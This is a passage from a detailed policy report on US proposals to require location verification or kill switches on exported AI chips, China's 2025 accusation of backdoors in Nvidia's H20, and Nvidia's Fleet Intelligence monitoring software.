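The clause is weaker than a ban because it limits only what the act tells Commerce to do. A separate clause in the June amendment preserves all the department's other powers under export law, and the amendment does not settle whether those powers already allow it to demand a kill switch as a condition of an export licence. Commerce would also have to study any other method it considered appropriate for preventing unauthorised "use, access, or exploitation" of chips, and it could then make improvements compulsory.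 A future administration might argue that Congress had merely declined to order a kill switch. Its opponents would reply that Congress had named kill switches as something it did not want, and they would probably have the stronger argument. But foreign buyers may not find it very reassuring to depend on how an American court interprets the statute.

The clause also doesn't stop a chipmaker from voluntarily adding a kill switch. A provision that barred Commerce from requiring remote disabling and banned the feature from all exported chips would address declared kill switches much more firmly, but it still couldn't prove that a particular chip had no hidden one.

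The 2025 drafts also suggest how the controls might expand. They would have Commerce look for improvements that served "any national security or foreign policy objective" it considered appropriate, which could easily include a tariff dispute. The June amendment drops that phrase from the study, keeps the aim of detecting diversion, and adds others, such as preserving American technology leadership and responding to industry feedback. It still allows regions and companies to be treated differently for foreign policy reasons.

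### Privacy and new vulnerabilities

The bill does not require remote disabling, so for an honest buyer the more immediate concern is that information could leak. The June amendment would let Commerce verify the owner and location of exported chips however it chose. Commerce could keep a record of each chip's location and current user, and could require designers, sellers, distributors and even those responsible for a chip's physical security to supply the information. The section itself sets no date for deleting the record and does not bar its use for other purposes. Rehman wants the record to be compulsory because it could help to verify a treaty later. That may be true, but a rival government might worry for the same reason, since the record would show the U.S. government where its companies' computing capacity is.

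CAIS Action Fund says that companies, rather than the government, would prove where chips are, and that pings would not enable government surveillance. The first claim fairly describes the ordinary procedure, but the second is too strong given the powers that drafts since 2025 would grant Commerce. The June text would also have Commerce look for ways to detect whether anyone has illegally "diverted or accessed" a chip. Detecting illegal access could require information about who is using a chip as well as where it is.

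Each draft would require Commerce to prioritize reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks, but only for the later, enhanced mechanisms. For the first round, the June amendment would instead require Commerce to consult experts in privacy and hardware security, among others, and says the mechanisms should follow best practice. Commerce would also have to explain how the rules could work in countries whose laws protect personal data or require it to be stored domestically.

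Commerce must study whether further mechanisms could introduce new weaknesses into chips, but the study is due two years after the act becomes law, a year after the first checks become compulsory. The May 2025 bills had the same order, with shorter deadlines. Dual EC and Juniper are good reasons to do the study first. The June amendment does at least specify that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a mechanism that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity. The 2025 drafts did not include the word "meaningfully", so the newer wording leaves room for a weakness that officials judge to be minor.

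The amendment would do little to help buyers judge this for themselves. It doesn't require chipmakers to publish the code that answers the pings or to let foreign experts inspect it, and it doesn't specify who would run the trusted servers.

### The chip industry and the bill's supporters

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and its competitor AMD among others, opposes the bill. In the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), issued on 3 March, the association's president, John Neuffer, rejected "blanket mandates" for untested and possibly infeasible mechanisms on chips. He warned that hasty legislation could undermine global trust in American semiconductors. His warning about trust applies to both versions of the legislation, but his complaint about blanket mandates fits the May 2025 bills, which were still the official text that day, better than the version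 with audits that the committee approved three weeks later.

DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies may have sound commercial reasons to verify location, but argues that a government mandate would give the impression that Washington was tightening its control over American AI technology, which would increase buyers' doubts about security and privacy. On this view, buyers could accept the software as a commercial product but distrust the same software if the law required it. The distinction has some basis, because a customer can negotiate with a supplier over what a commercial tool reports and may be able to switch it off, whereas a supplier under a legal requirement must also answer to the government.

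Supporters have focused on feasibility. CAIS Action Fund argues that pings would use the remote attestation already built into modern AI chips, so they would need only a software update and would introduce no new hardware vulnerabilities. It also points to working prototypes. Nvidia privately told Foster that the tracking was technically doable, according to Newsroom America's summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*. The industry's suggestion that the checks may be infeasible therefore looks weak, at least for a basic ping. It is less clear how well the checks would catch a determined smuggler, given the shortcomings CSET identified.

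The reply about vulnerabilities covers less than it appears to, because new software can be the weak point even when the hardware stays the same. Juniper's intruder, for example, changed only code. Still, adding a ping to an existing attestation system is a much smaller change than adding a licence check that can halt the chip. A flaw in the ping might expose a chip's location or let a smuggler fake it, whereas a flaw in the licence check could stop a data centre.

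In June 2026 a group of companies, including the location-checking firm GeoComply, sent a letter supporting the bill. GeoComply called better location verification a straightforward win for American security, NBC News reported. Such firms know how to detect people who fake their location, so their view on feasibility is useful. They could also gain customers from the law, while chipmakers could lose some.

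Huizenga has presented the bill as a compromise. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), he said that it had benefited from industry feedback and from technical help from the Trump administration, whose AI Action Plan recommends exploring location verification. The longer deadlines and the kill-switch clause are consistent with that account. But in June, NBC News described the association as still strongly opposed to the bill.

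### More exports or more buyers for Chinese chips

Supporters also argue that verification would help American companies sell more chips abroad. According to CAIS Action Fund, BIS faces a dilemma because broad export restrictions hinder smugglers but push honest customers towards Chinese suppliers, while approving more sales lets more chips leak to China. A reliable check would let officials approve sales to countries they now regard as risky. The *Chip Security Act* (Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga, 2025) made the same case in its May 2025 text, suggesting that verification could allow larger and faster shipments to more international partners.

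The legal incentive behind that prospect has weakened. Under the July and August 2025 drafts, Commerce could develop faster licensing for chips with enhanced mechanisms. The June 2026 amendment still calls for incentives but no longer mentions faster licensing, and it calls only for any recommendations from Commerce on relaxing the controls. A foreign buyer would have to accept the check without a guarantee of easier access later. Supporters would have a stronger argument if the act linked easier access to the check.

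The opposing prediction is that buyers who dislike American tracking will turn to Chinese chips. The drafters took this seriously enough to have Commerce compare American chips with foreign ones every year. In the 2025 drafts, Commerce could waive the requirements if foreign chips were undermining the act's goals, but only after trying a rule that extends American export controls to certain foreign-made products. Under the stricter June amendment, Commerce would have to find that the checks placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and that its other export powers had not dealt with the foreign competition. It would then have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis.

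For now, Huawei could hardly replace Nvidia worldwide, whatever buyers think of tracking, because it makes too few chips. CAIS Action Fund puts Huawei's output at 200,000 AI chips a year, against an estimated Chinese demand of 1.8 million for a single Nvidia model, the H20. But the industry is growing fast and the act would stay in force for years, so more buyers may be able to switch later. Governments and state-owned companies that value independence more than performance are the most likely to leave first.

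China's government has already used the bill in its case against American chips. When it summoned Nvidia over the H20 in July 2025, it cited American calls for tracking. A year later it denounced the plan to add the Chip Security Act and two other measures to the defence bill, calling the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

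### From the committee vote to the defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 on 26 March 2026. The congressional action record, as copied by wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*, lists a vote "by the Yeas and Nays: 42 - 0", and Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act* gives the same result. Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026), published the afternoon of the vote, instead described a voice vote, which is not counted. It may have been describing an earlier vote, since House committees often hold a voice vote before members ask for a count.

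The sponsors then tried to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy law that Congress almost always passes. E&E News' *House blocks NDAA wind permitting amendments* reports that the House committee that decides which amendments reach the floor allowed more than 300 and blocked hundreds of others. Huizenga's chip amendment was apparently among those blocked. The list in House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* includes his amendment on sharing missile technology with Australia and Britain, but not the one on chips. The House passed its defence bill by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, according to MeriTalk.

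The Chip Security Act had a better chance in the Senate. Office of Sen. Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026), a reposted news item, reported on 15 July that the act would be in the manager's amendment, a package of changes backed by the senators in charge of the defence bill. The package would also include the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress a say in chip sales to China, and the MATCH Act, which would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. The White House had not yet taken a public position on any of the three. Democrats had just voted against opening debate on the defence bill, partly because of the Iran war, and the Senate's version stalled.

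A measure included in a Senate draft can still be removed. The Senate's 2025 defence bill contained another chip measure, the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority over buyers in China. Negotiators removed it that December after reported resistance from the White House, according to an article from *The Hill* reposted by Spiegelstuff (2025). Opponents hoped for the same outcome again. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026) urged Congress in November to keep measures that would harm the AI chip industry out of the bill.

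On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of bills on chip sales to China that members of that committee wanted in the final defence package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The Chip Security Act was not yet law, and lawmakers were still negotiating the contents of the defence act. The choice of text would matter to chip owners because the committee's version, unlike Huizenga's June amendment, makes reports of failed checks compulsory. If Congress passes either version in December 2026, Commerce will have until December 2027 to introduce the first checks. Rehman calculates that enhanced mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after the act passes.

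## China's summons of Nvidia over the H20 chip

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which polices the internet and data security, summoned Nvidia to explain suspected backdoors in the H20, an AI chip made for Chinese customers. The regulator used American calls for chip tracking against the company. At the time, the Chip Security Act had been before Congress for less than three months, and no committee had voted on it. The CAC appears never to have published a technical finding to support its suspicion, but sales of the chip suffered within weeks.

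### A chip cut down to fit the export rules

Nvidia introduced the H20, a cut-down version of its H100, in 2023, after American rules had stopped it from selling better chips to China. Wang Xinxi, a Chinese technology columnist quoted by Asia Times, considered the H20 weaker in raw computing power than Huawei's Ascend 910B. Wang thought Chinese companies still bought it because it moves data to and from memory quickly and runs CUDA, the Nvidia software on which many developers depend.

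On 9 April 2025, the American government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. According to Nvidia's April 2025 filing, officials justified the rule by saying that buyers might use the chips in a supercomputer, and added five days later that it would last indefinitely. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter. It took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments, according to its May 2025 results. Shortly before Nvidia disclosed the rule, *The H20 Problem*, a paper from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had called for an end to the shipments. It also recommended that BIS track chips after export.

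Washington reversed itself in July. Nvidia announced on its blog that it was applying to sell the H20 again and that the government had promised to grant the licences. Nvidia then ordered 300,000 more chips, worth about $3.6 billion, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Asia Times describes the reversal as part of an exchange, agreed in London in June, in which China resumed shipments of rare earth minerals. China's Ministry of Commerce denied having asked for the reversal.

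According to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the US Treasury and Commerce secretaries publicly called the H20 a "fourth-generation" product and said that selling it could slow Huawei's growth in China. Chinese scepticism about the chip rose sharply. The White House's AI Action Plan, published in late July, recommended exploring "new and existing location verification features" on advanced chips. Chinese readers could easily take "existing" to mean that the chips already had such features.

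On 21 July, ten days before the CAC summoned Nvidia, China's Ministry of State Security warned on the messaging app WeChat that some foreign chips, devices and software might contain deliberate backdoors. Through these, a manufacturer could turn on a camera or collect data. The ministry advised people in sensitive jobs to use Chinese chips and operating systems.

### The text of the notice

The CAC's notice is a few sentences long. In Geopolitechs' translation, the CAC says that Nvidia's computing chips have recently been exposed as having serious security issues. It adds that American lawmakers have called for tracking features in exported chips, and that American AI experts have revealed that Nvidia's "tracking and location" and "remote shutdown" technologies are "already mature". It requires Nvidia to explain the risks from "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20 and to submit supporting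 materials.

The notice never describes a backdoor or identifies a firmware version. It discusses Nvidia's technology in general and then the H20, without connecting the two. Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025), from a Chinese business publication, made that connection itself, reporting that the regulator had asserted a backdoor vulnerability because the tracking and shutdown technologies were built into the H20. The official English report, a dispatch from the state news agency Xinhua that China Daily published as *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), is more cautious and says only that the chips "have been alleged" to pose serious risks.

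The CAC cited the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, each of which lets officials summon a company when they find a significant risk. A summons is not normally a penalty, and even if the CAC had found that Nvidia had failed to fix or report a flaw, the fine would have been at most 500,000 yuan (about $70,000). A formal cybersecurity review, which the CAC had not announced, was a greater threat. The American memory-chip maker Micron failed one in May 2023, less than two months after the review began. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's products, and many other Chinese companies became wary of them.

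The personal information law also allows officials to make a company that handles personal data pay for an outside audit. It is doubtful that the law would cover a chip seller, and the CAC in any case asked for explanations and documents. According to Chinascope, which summarises Chinese media, Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, said that Nvidia's denial lacked technical evidence and that building trust would take technical audits, code reviews or third-party verification. Neither side appears to have published what Nvidia submitted.

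### The unnamed American experts

The notice does not name its experts, and the German technology site heise could not identify them. In *"Sophisticated" backdoors* (2025), heise also said it knew of no confirmation that the tracking and shutdown technologies existed in mature form.

The most likely origin is a Reuters article from almost three months earlier, *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). In it, Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who has designed chips, said that the technology for tracking chips was readily available and that much of it was already built into Nvidia's products. Independent technical experts interviewed by Reuters agreed. The article also quoted Tim Fist, who co-wrote the CNAS report on governable chips, as saying that tracking would help BIS decide which chips to investigate.

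If this Reuters article was the CAC's source, the notice was accurate about tracking but overstated the case for remote shutdown, which nobody in the article called mature. Foster wanted to prevent unlicensed chips from starting up, but Reuters reported that this would be more complex than checking location, and Foster spoke of beginning discussions with chipmakers about how to do it.

Chinese state media cited American politics more than American research. On 10 August, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, published a long attack on the H20. According to Tech Edition's *Nvidia's H20 chip faces growing distrust in China amid alleged backdoors* (2025), the account cited an American surveillance effort from 1992, apparently the beginnings of the Clipper chip, and the tracking bill of May 2025. Tech Edition does not mention the account citing any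 think-tank paper. The CNAS proposal for operating licences would have supported the account's argument better than either example, although the CNAS report denies that such a system needs a backdoor.

### What is known about the H20 itself

The dispute conflated three claims with very different levels of evidence: that a chip could have such features, that American politicians want them, and that the H20 has them.

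Tracking is certainly possible. Two people with direct knowledge told Reuters that Google already tracks its own AI chips across its data centres, and Nvidia's location software has since made this hard to dispute. Remote disabling is also plausible, since the H20 derives from the H100, and Petrie thought the H100's hardware was nearly sufficient for offline licensing. But none of this shows that Nvidia had shipped either feature. Wang Xinxi similarly treated possibility as grounds for suspicion, writing that because Nvidia's chips have private areas with encrypted data, "it is technically possible to add a backdoor", and that Nvidia "may have already added location-tracking functions".

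John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the US House committee on competition with China, told Reuters in May that requiring chip tracking had strong support in both parties. Support for disabling chips was much narrower. Foster favoured the idea, but the July redraft of the bill dropped even the study that might have led to it.

No public technical evidence supports the claim about the H20. The CAC named no test, and the Chinese commentary that followed mostly discussed possibilities. For example, MLex's *Chinese experts flag data theft, AI security risks* (2025) describes an analysis in a state-affiliated outlet that warned of potential surveillance and data theft and called for stronger reviews to detect backdoors in imported chips. The outlet would surely have mentioned a backdoor in the H20 if it had known of one.

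The lack of a published finding counts somewhat against the claim that the H20 has a backdoor. The chip had been on sale since 2023, so Chinese laboratories had plenty of samples, and the government would have gained a great deal by revealing a backdoor in an American chip. But this doesn't prove that the chip has no backdoor, because intelligence agencies sometimes keep a discovery secret to exploit it, and backdoors can go undetected. Crypto AG's customers used rigged machines for decades without finding the flaw.

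Public reassurances about the H20 also prove little. Notebookcheck, a hardware review site, stated that the chip has no hardware tracking module, but a location check based on signal timing would not need one. Nvidia said that its chips contain no backdoors and repeated this in a blog post in August, but its denial is weak evidence because it is the company under suspicion.

In *For Nvidia*, George Chen (2025), a consultant at The Asia Group, reported a version of the concern that fits the evidence better. He wrote that people close to the CAC worried the United States might one day threaten China's security by remotely disabling Nvidia chips, and that the regulator wanted to warn American companies in advance. That fear does not require a backdoor in the H20, only that Nvidia can sign new firmware and that Washington can give Nvidia orders, both of which were true. If Chen's account is right,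 the regulator had a reasonable worry about later chips but publicly made an unsupported accusation against the current one.

### Pressure on Chinese buyers

The day after the summons, a commentary headlined "Nvidia, how can I trust you?" demanded "convincing security proofs", according to Reuters' *China state media says Nvidia must provide 'security proofs' to regain trust*. The commentary did not specify what would count as proof. Many news outlets attributed it to the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's official newspaper, and treated it as a message from the leadership.

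China Media Project, which studies Chinese state media, found that the commentary never appeared in the printed paper. Meng Fanzhe, a young editor, posted it with a video to the newspaper's commentary account on WeChat. Meng wrote that "safeguarding cybersecurity is just as important as protecting national territory", but signed off informally as the reader's "Party newspaper commentary guy". The post did not carry the title that marks an official statement of the leadership's views. China Media Project's director, David Bandurski, read the post as deliberate intimidation at a lower level of authority. That seems right, and using a lower level of authority would have left Beijing free to soften its position later.

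Nine days later, Yuyuan Tantian published a blunter article arguing that the H20 was unsafe and that it was neither green nor advanced, two complaints unrelated to backdoors. It added that "we certainly have the option not to buy it", according to the translation in Reuters' *China Knocks Nvidia H20 GPUs As Unsafe, Not Advanced* (2025).

The private guidance probably mattered more. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported on 12 August that authorities had sent notices to a range of companies over the previous few weeks, discouraging them from using the H20. The notices were worded most strongly against its use in government and national-security work, by both state-owned and private companies. Within a week, the Chinese internet company Tencent said it had enough chips and no plans to buy H20s, according to a press summary in ETO's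 *NVIDIA's H20s under scrutiny* (2025).

George Chen had expected sales to remain strong, and so had Nvidia when it placed its order with TSMC. Capital Brief's *Nvidia beats earnings, launches US$60b buyback but shares fall* quotes a filing in which Nvidia said that the US government had granted some H20 licences in August, but that it had not yet shipped any chips under them. Nvidia thought it could sell $2–5 billion worth in the following quarter if the political problems eased. Some of the delay may have come from the American side, because US officials expected Nvidia to hand over 15% of its revenue from the sales. This unusual arrangement also raised concerns in Beijing.

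### Beijing rations the H200

Late in 2025 the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, pressed staff to approve the sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Congressional records described in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) list the Nvidia and AMD chips the bureau approved between December 2025 and May 2026. The entries are marked "Approved, not shipped".

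Beijing held back most of the deliveries. In April 2026 the American commerce secretary said that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to Chinese companies, and in mid-July Li's *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026) still described deliveries as negligible. That month, Chinese officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training AI models. For inference (running finished models), officials wanted them to prioritize Chinese chips. The Reuters report on this guidance, published by AsiaOne as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), says total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips.

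The first H200 chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, under import licences that officials granted case by case. James (2026) explained in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company had American permission for up to about 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside mainland China. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* noted that Hong Kong, where the chips had to stay, lacked the power to run them.

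Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong by early November. That figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in its third quarter. For 600,000 chips, that would be only $4,000 each, while the weaker H20 had cost about $12,000. Perhaps customers had not yet paid for most of the stock, or the estimate was too high. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, left sales of these chips to China out of the company's forecast. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia was no longer shipping them.

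Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's chips. Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, and smaller quantities arrived through intermediaries. By late October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million units of a less powerful Nvidia graphics card, the RTX Pro 5500, worth over $35 billion in total at list prices. This spending suggests that the buyers did not seriously expect Nvidia's chips to be used against them, although companies with few alternatives may accept a risk that their government would not.

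Chinese officials said little in public about backdoors in the H200. On 12 November, a reporter asked Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning about reports that Northwestern Polytechnical University, a state institution, had bought several of the chips despite American controls. According to Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026), Mao knew nothing of the case but objected to America's "overstretching of the concept of national security". Chinese officials had made that complaint about Washington for years, though by then American companies could have said the same of Beijing.

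### Security, bargaining or help for Huawei

Three explanations of Beijing's conduct were in circulation from the first week, and they predict different things about what it would do next.

If officials mainly feared a backdoor, they should have restricted the chips most where a leak or shutdown would do the most harm. The August 2025 guidance did that by emphasizing government and security work. The later rule on training and inference is harder to interpret. A sudden shutdown of inference chips would interrupt services people were using, while a shutdown of training chips would mostly delay future models, so a cautious government might well keep foreign chips out of inference. But a government that feared data theft would have kept them out of training too, since companies develop their most valuable models there.

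Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20 but allowed a limited supply of the H200, even though the two chips belong to the same generation and Nvidia signs the firmware for both. One could argue that the H20 was more suspect because Nvidia made it specially for China, much as Crypto AG made rigged versions for particular customers, but no Chinese official seems to have made that argument. A simpler explanation is that China could replace the H20 with domestic chips but not the H200. Huawei could already compete with the H20 on computing power, whereas Reuters reported that Chinese alternatives had yet to match the H200.

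That pattern fits the second explanation, support for Chinese chipmakers, very well. Chinese observers made the same point at the time. In a note since removed, the research firm ICwise called the CAC's review a reminder to domestic companies not to depend too heavily on a single chip. Liang Zhenpeng, an industry analyst, expected the affair to speed up the adoption of Chinese processors in data centres. One commentator quoted by Asia Times said that "in the end, companies that use Chinese AI chips will win."

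Trade bargaining best explains the timing. The summons came two days after American and Chinese officials finished talks in Stockholm and about two weeks after Washington allowed H20 sales to China again. Chen Kai, a writer in Fujian, thought the Trump administration had expected gratitude and easy access to rare earths, and "did not expect Nvidia to face security probes". Tilly Zhang of the research firm Gavekal Dragonomics argued that stronger domestic chips had let Beijing use Nvidia's hardware as leverage. Charlie Chai of 86Research expected mainly symbolic pressure because Chinese developers depended so much on Nvidia's CUDA software.

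But bargaining doesn't explain the next fifteen months well. Washington granted the H20 licences, allowed the H200 and then sped up approvals, but Beijing still refused large imports. It may have been holding out for something better, such as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. According to Reuters' sources, another reason was its reluctance to depend more on American technology. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* had identified the same conflict when the H20 returned: the Trump administration wanted to keep China dependent on American AI technology, while Beijing wanted to become self-reliant.

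Dependence is itself a security concern, so the first two explanations overlap. In April 2025 the United States cut off H20 sales to China with a letter to Nvidia. It needed no backdoor or kill switch to do this, and chips already in China kept working. An enforcement feature would extend that power from future deliveries to chips already installed, so a government worried about dependence had good reason to object even before such a feature existed. The American proposals also gave Beijing a convenient public argument for a policy it probably would have pursued anyway.

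An independent audit of the H20, like the one Wang Peng suggested, could have tested the accusation in the notice. It might have reassured some private companies, particularly if Chinese experts had taken part. It probably would not have changed the import policy much, because even if the chip had no backdoor, Washington could still have ordered Nvidia to stop selling it.

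## Nvidia's denial of backdoors and its later location software

In August 2025, soon after the Chinese summons, Nvidia responded to both its accusers in Beijing and the American politicians whose proposals they had cited. It wrote in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, that its chips have no backdoors or kill switches and should never have them. Four months later, it announced optional software that can estimate a chip's location. In November 2026, it required specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use that software, now called Fleet Intelligence.

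### The case against built-in controls

Nvidia began by listing systems that depend on its chips, including hospital scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars. It wrote that some pundits and policymakers wanted controls that could disable the chips remotely "without user knowledge and consent". Nvidia objected that any such control would be a single point of failure, whereas good security relies on several layers of protection so that no one flaw can bring down a system. It also argued that hackers and hostile states could try to take over a kill switch, and that the owner could never remove it because it would be hardwired. Nvidia compared this to buying a car from a dealer who keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

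Supporters of kill switches had pointed to mobile phones, which people can locate or wipe remotely. Nvidia replied that these functions are optional software features under the user's control. It said it had always supported open software that monitors and repairs systems with the customer's consent.

The best-known American proposals are for disclosed controls, not secret backdoors. CNAS published its plan for operating licences, so buyers would know about the licences, although they might have little choice about accepting them. Nvidia was right when it wrote that no secret backdoor can be a good one, but its opponents were mostly asking for a disclosed control.

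The concern about single points of failure is valid for offline licensing, but the key that signs Nvidia's firmware is already a single point of failure. Licensing would make theft of that key more dangerous, because the chips would already have a working off switch for the thief to use.

Juniper's experience supports Nvidia's warning about attackers, because an intruder there took over an existing mechanism by replacing one constant. Nvidia instead cited the Clipper chip, a weaker example. It wrote that researchers had found flaws that could let malicious parties tamper with the software, but Blaze's attack let users evade the wiretap and did not expose anyone's calls. Nvidia also recalled how quickly governments and companies had worked together to fix Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in ordinary processors. Nobody had a legitimate reason to keep those accidental flaws, whereas somebody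 wants a declared control, so one has to weigh its benefits against the risk.

Nvidia contrasts optional software with fixed hardware, but whether a feature is optional is separate from whether it is in software or hardware. A phone-finding feature is acceptable mainly because the owner can turn it off, and that would still be true if part of it were in hardware. A supplier or government can also make software compulsory. Software is easier to repair than silicon, but it is also easier to alter unnoticed, as happened with Juniper's software.

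Most of the argument is much weaker against a location check that cannot disable anything. A thief with a chip's identity key could deceive the regulator but could not stop the owner's work. Nvidia's post doesn't discuss location checks separately. The closest it comes is the word "spyware" in its title, which would fairly describe a check that reported on owners without telling them. CAIS Action Fund replied to Nvidia that a backdoor gives hidden, undocumented access and a documented ping does not, which seems right. But the group was wrong to add that the Chip Security Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches, because the bill's clause does not amount to a ban.

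Nvidia's warning about attackers still applies to a location check, though less strongly, because any program added to a server gives an intruder one more thing to attack. Chinese critics had asked for "independent validation", which the post names as part of good security, but the post identifies no outside body that had examined the H20 or any other chip.

### What Fleet Intelligence reads

Nvidia announced the software in December 2025 as an opt-in service for monitoring the health of large numbers of chips. The company repeated that its chips have no kill switches or backdoors and added that they have no "hardware tracking technology". The announcement mentions location mainly as a way to group machines on a dashboard, and it does not mention smuggling. An early Nvidia product page called the service GPU Health, but it had its present name by its general release in 2026. Nvidia was by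 then offering it free to owners, operators and cloud tenants.

To use the service, an operator installs a small program, the agent, on each server and enrols it using a code from Nvidia. The agent reads data about the machine and sends it to Nvidia's cloud service. It also collects signed measurements from each supported chip, once a day by default. Nvidia's attestation service compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia created when it built the firmware, and reports a pass or a fail.

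Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists the data the agent reads and gives a reason for each item. Most of the reasons are ordinary maintenance, but Nvidia, or anyone else who obtained the data, could learn more from some of it than maintenance requires.

| What the agent reads | Nvidia's stated reason | What it could also reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The server's public internet address | Tracing outside access and auditing | The chip's approximate location |
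| Each chip's serial number | Warranty and inventory | Whether chips sold to one company have reached another |
| How busy the chip is, and which number formats it is using | Tuning performance | Hints about whether it is training a model or running one |
| Traffic between linked chips | Finding bottlenecks and faults | Whether many chips are working on the same job |
| Power use and temperature | Saving energy and preventing damage | When large jobs start and stop |

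This data does not include the content of a customer's work, such as the text used to train a model, but the agent collects much more than a timed location check needs. The service keeps the data for 365 days unless the customer changes the setting, according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*.

Nvidia (2026) published the agent's code, with instructions for compiling it, under the Apache licence, which lets anyone read, change and redistribute it. Operators can also have the agent write its output to a local file and examine it. This is a good answer to the charge that the agent is spyware, but Nvidia has promised open code only for the agent, not for the cloud service that interprets the data.

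The published agent also cannot change or stop a chip. Nvidia describes it as read-only, and TechSpot notes that Nvidia might see a chip in a forbidden region but could not use the software to switch it off. The operator, however, can switch off the agent: Nvidia's manual for it, *Usage*, gives commands for stopping it, withdrawing a machine from the service and collecting data without a network connection. Nvidia also documents a separate setting that turns off attestation.

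Those commands generally need administrator rights, and the agent appears to run with those rights. An attacker who slipped code into an update might therefore do much more than the published agent does, including interrupting the server's work. But an operator can delay an update until its own engineers have read the new code.

### How it estimates a location

Fleet Intelligence estimates a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, which draws on a Reuters report, says the estimate is about as accurate as looking up an internet address. Briefly's *Nvidia developing new service to track GPU health, location*, a news summary, says the software compares response times with a table of expected values.

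If that description is right, the method could be weaker than a strict limit based on the speed of light. Suppose the table gives 30 milliseconds as the normal reply time from Malaysia, and a smuggled chip in China can answer the same server in 20. The chip can delay its reply by 10 milliseconds and appear to be in Malaysia. Using several servers would make this harder, since it would have to match the expected reply time for every server at once.

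Outsiders cannot easily check which method Nvidia uses. Nvidia's list of collected data contains no reply times, so the cloud service probably measures them when the agent connects. In that case, the agent's open-source code would not show how Nvidia converts reply times into a location.

Some of the location data comes from the operator. Customers sort their machines into "compute zones", which can represent data centres, states or countries. According to Nvidia's *Inventory*, in the current version the operator gives the zone label to the agent, which passes it on. A smuggler could therefore label a server in Shenzhen "Malaysia". Anyone checking the label would have to rely on the timing or the internet address, and a relay in Malaysia could disguise the address.

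Attestation is meant to make a chip's identity harder to fake, but Fleet Intelligence supports it only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Chips from the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, H200 and H20, can send health data without attestation. A Hopper chip's serial number is therefore only as reliable as the server reporting it, and the server's owner could modify the agent to report a false one. A closed-source agent would make this harder but would not prevent it, since the owner controls the machine.

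Openness therefore reassures the user but cannot reassure the regulator. Daily attestation shows that a genuine chip is running approved firmware. It doesn't show where the chip is unless the service also times the signed reply.

### CSET on accuracy and cost

CSET compared ways of checking a chip's location by how verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable they are. It preferred timed pings, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results, over inventory software and inspections by video or post. CSET described the cost as "feasible but non-trivial". IAPS had estimated in 2024 that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. That estimate probably excludes the data centre inspections that CSET's plan would also need.

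CSET's estimate of the best-case accuracy is about 20 miles (32 km), according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). CAIS Action Fund had given about 50 miles. Either is accurate enough to tell Kuala Lumpur from Shanghai, but 20 miles might not separate a data centre in Singapore from one just across the strait in Malaysia. Pings therefore intrude on privacy less than the IAPS report suggested when it predicted they would identify individual data centres. This limited accuracy matters less for Fleet Intelligence, which sends Nvidia the server's internet address anyway.

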